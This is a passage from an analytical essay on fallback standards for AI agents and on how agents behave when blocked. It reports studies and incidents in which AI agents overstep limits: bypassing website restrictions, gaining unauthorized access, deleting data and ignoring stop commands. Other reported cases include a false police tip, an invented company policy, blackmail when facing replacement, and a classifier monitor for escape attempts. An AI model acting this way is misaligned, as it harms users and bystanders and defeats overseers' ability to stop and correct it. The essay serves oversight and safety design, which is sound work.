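Both protocols have changed so quickly that a fallback standard written now could soon be out of date. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong in its details. A version comparison from the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over A2A in August 2026, lists "rejected" as one of the new states in version 1.0. A fallback standard based on the earlier states might have had no separate way to express a refusal.

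MCP's tasks changed even more. They appeared in November 2025 as an experimental feature, and by July 2026 the protocol's maintainers had moved them out of the core standard. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks extension*, this was to let the feature develop through real use before it becomes part of the core. Canceling a task used to return its state but now returns only an acknowledgment, so anyone who had built a fallback on the old reply would have had to rewrite it within eight months.

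In March 2026, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* named two gaps found in production: rules for retrying after a temporary failure and rules for how long a server keeps results. It added that this kind of improvement is possible only once people are using a feature. The August roadmap includes a plan to move tasks into the main specification when they are mature, but doesn't mention retry rules.

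Setting a rule early can go wrong, as it did with Germany's solar inverters, which had to be retrofitted. But a mistake in a fallback extension should be much easier to correct, because software is much easier to change than equipment on a roof, and an A2A agent can offer an old and a new version of the protocol side by side.

Waiting has drawbacks too. If every supplier describes its fallbacks in its own way, purchasing agents will face the same kind of inconsistency as the controllers who handled drones with a different lost-link procedure for each operator. Extensions are a reasonable compromise, since a few companies can try one and revise it without changing the protocol for everyone else.

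Such an extension would do better to standardize what an agent reports after a failure than to prescribe a single fallback, because no fallback suits every task. An agent can release reserved stock, but it can't unsend an email, and after a half-finished bank transfer it may be safer to leave everything as it is until a person has looked at it. In each case, the other side needs to know which steps the agent completed, which of them it will undo and by when, and whom to call.

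## Whether AI agents behave as stated when they are blocked

A supplier can state on its agent's card that the agent releases reserved stock when it fails, but buyers benefit only if the agent does so. Two TCAS units break a tie the same way every time because the rule is in their code. But a language-model agent's choices usually involve some randomness, so the same agent can react to the same obstacle in different ways.

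### What the developers publish

The companies that build AI models publish documents on how they want the models to behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers obstacles such as a failed test or a denied permission. Claude may report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than getting around a safeguard. Claude should be slow to conclude that a situation isn't real or that a rule doesn't apply. If it is unsure during a long task, it should look for a way to ask a person while it keeps working. Pausing is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Claude may object to attempts to correct it or shut it down, but it must not undermine them.

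The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on agreement in advance. An agent on a long task should stay within a scope its user has accepted. The scope covers which side effects are tolerable and when the agent must pause for approval, and it must set a time or condition after which the agent stops until someone renews its permission.

Suppose a purchasing agent finds that a supplier's price list needs a password it doesn't have. An outsider could tell from these documents that the agent shouldn't try to get past the login, but not whether it would look for the prices elsewhere first, how long it would wait for a person to answer, or whether it would cancel reservations it had already made. Both companies leave such choices to the model's judgment or to the user's instructions, which the supplier never sees. That is sensible for software that does thousands of kinds of work,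 but it makes the documents closer to a professional code of conduct than to the set procedure a pilot follows when the radio fails.

### Hospital tasks that keep getting harder

*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) studied what agents plan to do when one problem follows another. Its twelve tasks came from earlier work with healthcare staff and other stakeholders. Five were set in an emergency department, three in long-term rehabilitation and four in a sleep clinic. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each went through every task five times, for a total of 120 runs.

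Each run had a light, a medium and a heavy stage, and each stage brought bad news about the technology, the person the agent was serving and the workplace. In one run, the agent was registering a patient with a cut finger. At the light stage, a data transfer timed out, and the agent planned to retry and carry on. At the medium stage, the transfer failed again and the patient's bandage was getting soaked. The agent called clinical staff and switched to a minimal registration procedure. At the heavy stage, the system was down, there was no manual alternative, and the patient's hand was going numb. The agent planned an emergency alert and stopped trying to register the patient.

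The researchers separated recovery from escalation by coding who the task depended on. An agent could move the task forward alone, move it forward while asking for help, or leave its core to a person. Comforting the patient or saving data while waiting did not count as moving the task forward.

| Plans, out of 120 | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued alone | 110 | 9 | 0 |
| Continued while asking for help | 10 | 57 | 32 |
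| Left the core of the task to a person | 0 | 54 | 88 |

The agents clearly moved from recovery to escalation, although the scripts pushed them that way by removing other options. It was harder to predict when they would hand over to a person. At the medium stage, always guessing each model's more common choice would have correctly predicted whether it left the core of the task to a person in 68% of GPT-5.5's plans and 58% of Claude's. Some of the variation in each model's choices comes from differences between the twelve tasks.

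The researchers measured consideration for others with nine further codes, in four groups. These are the counts for the plans:

| Group | What the plan did | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Changed or suspended the task | 5 | 82 | 115 |
| Context | Weighed evidence or consequences | 21 | 70 | 45 |
| People | Responded to someone's need for support | 59 | 94 | 95 |
| People | Monitored the person's condition | 6 | 23 | 49 |
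| Role | Stated a limit of its ability or authority | 8 | 40 | 44 |
| Role | Went beyond its assigned role | 6 | 23 | 49 |
| Workflow | Tried another way to do the task | 104 | 59 | 31 |
| Workflow | Gave a particular role or team a concrete task | 5 | 59 | 62 |
| Workflow | Brought in two or more departments | 0 | 61 | 86 |

The codes record only whether something happened, regardless of whether it was a good idea. For example, the agent registering the patient also told her to keep pressure on the bandage and raise her hand, which is reasonable first aid but not a registration clerk's job. Agents acted outside their roles more often as conditions worsened, so a description of an agent's role was least informative when the people around it most needed to know what it would do.

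Many requests for help were also vague. All 120 plans at the heavy stage asked for human support, but only 62 gave a particular role or team something specific to do. Bai and colleagues argue that a handover needs a definite recipient, a request, the evidence behind it, a statement of what the agent will keep doing, and confirmation that someone has taken over.

The researchers also asked each agent for an internal assessment, separate from its plan. At the heavy stage, Claude mentioned something it could not do in 46 of 60 assessments but in only 12 of 60 plans. GPT-5.5 did so in 16 assessments and 22 plans. People who relied on Claude's plans would often have missed a limit that Claude could describe when asked.

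All of this concerns plans that the agents wrote in reply to a script. They had no tools, so none faced an obstacle it could have got around.

### What Claude did on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that during tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, contrary to its constitution.

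In one case, which involved no restriction, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website in July to send a false tip about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the message included the sentence "I may have information regarding this case." Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the site filtered out the tip as spam before it reached detectives.

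Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This prevents a repeat during those tests but doesn't change what Claude would do with web access elsewhere.

The police heard about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune reported that they called the two-month delay in detecting and disclosing it "unacceptable". A published fallback would have been of little use to them, because they didn't know that an AI agent was using their website. Prokerala reports that the disclosures led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

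Some critics distrust the company's research for a different reason. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that researchers can set up simulations to get a particular outcome. He was discussing an earlier simulation in which Claude leaked information. He added that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as very dangerous. His first point applies less to the October report, since the websites were real. But a collection of known cases can't establish how often agents get around a restriction instead of stopping.

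### The same obstacle on different runs

Repeated tests are better evidence of whether AI agents behave as stated when they are blocked. In one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

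A short test could easily have missed this. If each run has the same independent chance of going wrong, the probability that five runs all go well is

(34/43)⁵ ≈ 31%

and for ten runs it is still about 10%. The 21% itself is specific to this test. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, and the exercise consisted of getting past defenses.

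A model's understanding of its situation also affects what it does, but doesn't fully determine it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. But Anthropic reports that when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still went ahead.

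Rates in ordinary use seem to be far lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model card, reports that the company's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. But most responses don't involve a restriction. If one in 100 does, the rate among those could be as high as 1%, and that is the rate needed to predict what a blocked agent will do.

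A test of a fallback should therefore repeat the same obstacle many times and count how often the agent follows the fallback its operator published. Yao and colleagues' benchmark τ-bench scores ordinary tasks similarly, by the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If an agent follows its fallback with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it does so in all k attempts is pᵏ. An agent that complies 95% of the time would have only a 66% chance of complying in all of eight blocked tasks.

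### What users could know, see, stop and undo

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents that occurred outside the laboratory from two public databases. They sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and one incident could involve several. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent led the work.

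| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | Unclear that it is an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| During the task | Unclear where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| During the task | Limited view of what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| During the task | Too little control over it | 45 | 36 |
| During the task | Agent goes beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
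| After an error | Nobody notices in time | 114 | 38 |
| After an error | No time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
| After an error | Attempt to stop it or hand over fails | 25 | 17 |
| After an error | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavior drifts | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Old permissions extend to new uses | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | User becomes dependent | 49 | 5 |

The numbers come from incidents that journalists and others reported, so they can't show how common each failure is. Most high-autonomy incidents are also recent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of autonomy from that of newer products. The individual cases show more about what people could do once an agent went wrong.

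Sometimes users didn't know they were dealing with an AI. A support agent for the coding tool Cursor signed its replies "Sam" and explained a login problem by citing a company policy that didn't exist. Customers believed the policy was official, and some reportedly canceled their subscriptions. In another case, a user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

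Stopping an agent could be just as hard. A researcher at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email and repeatedly sent it commands to stop from her phone, but it kept deleting. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 messages. In another case, a coding agent erased a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for any announcement to help.

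Whether the damage can be undone depends on what the action left intact. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and then reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The member had no connection with the agent or its user, like the drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a company deploys the agent, as well as on the model. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the same model had been unable to make payments, it could only have given him a list.

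### Training a fallback and enforcing it

A developer can train the model to follow its fallback, or surround the model with ordinary software that makes certain actions impossible. Training can cover situations that nobody listed in advance. The Jerusalem Post recounts simulations from 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios when it faced replacement or conflicting goals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) later trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. A company that trains its agent on a few blocked tasks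 may likewise get good behavior on those tasks but little improvement on others.

Later models also do better, but not in every condition. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports a failure rate on one test of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. When testers wrote the start of the response themselves, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18–25% of coding tests. An agent therefore usually follows its trained fallback, but how reliably it does so depends on how it got into the situation.

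Limits on an AI agent have to be enforced outside the conversation with the model. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues explain that a prohibition typed into a prompt is just another request the agent weighs against others. Approval steps are stronger, but they can fail too. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. People who approve requests all day may also stop reading them.

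Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an enforced fallback that the company built for its own tests. A classifier watches for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. When it detects this, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An outsider could predict this response much more exactly than anything in the constitution, because the trigger, action and alert are all fixed. The weak point is that the classifier has to recognise the attempt.

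Enforced blocks can also leave users uninformed. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) reports small informal tests of Claude Code over two days, in which most failures to read a web page happened before Claude saw it. The software refused some sites before sending any request, using a list whose criteria Anthropic doesn't publish. Most of the time, Claude had not read the page itself. The restriction worked, but a user who got a fluent answer might not have realised that Claude's access was restricted.

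| What goes wrong | Trained fallback | Enforced fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is tempted to get around a block | Usually prevents it, but not on every run | Prevents it if the software recognises the action |
| The agent ignores a command to stop | Makes this less likely | Ends the program from outside |
| The agent does more than the user asked | Helps if the agent understands the request | Helps only if the extra action needs a permission it lacks |
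| The agent gives a vague or incomplete report | Can improve the report | Can supply a log of its actions |
| The agent doesn't notice that it has failed | Doesn't start | Doesn't start |

The two remedies work best together. Suppose an agent would otherwise bypass restrictions 100 times in a month. If training prevents 90 of these attempts and software catches 80% of the other ten, two get through. This assumes that the software catches the same share of the remaining ten as it would of all 100. More would get through if the attempts that training fails to prevent are those that look most like ordinary work, which may be the case.

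Stricter software also interrupts more legitimate work. If a company's agents take a million ordinary actions a day and the software wrongly stops 0.1% of them, it sends people 1,000 false alerts. At five minutes each, those alerts take 83 hours of work a day. A fault that affected many agents at once could overwhelm the staff with requests, as the blackout did to Waymo's staff.

### Failures that the agent does not notice

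An agent that doesn't detect its own failure won't trigger its fallback. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from the company Lovable that wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so the check admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed over 18,000 user records. The agent had met no obstacle, so it had no reason to stop and ask. Software that blocks forbidden actions wouldn't have stopped it either, because it was allowed to write code. Similarly, the Cruise car misread its collision and carried out the wrong fallback.

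The hospital study can't show how often agents miss their own failures. Nearly all the plans at the medium stage mentioned the current problem, but the script had just told the agents about it.

Someone other than the agent has to check the result. A program that tried to log in to each Lovable application as a stranger would have found the reversed check at once, and its alarm could have started a fallback. Time limits on reservations help when an agent crashes silently, but not when it quotes the wrong price on time. To catch a wrong price, the supplier has to compare the quote with its own price database before the buyer relies on it.
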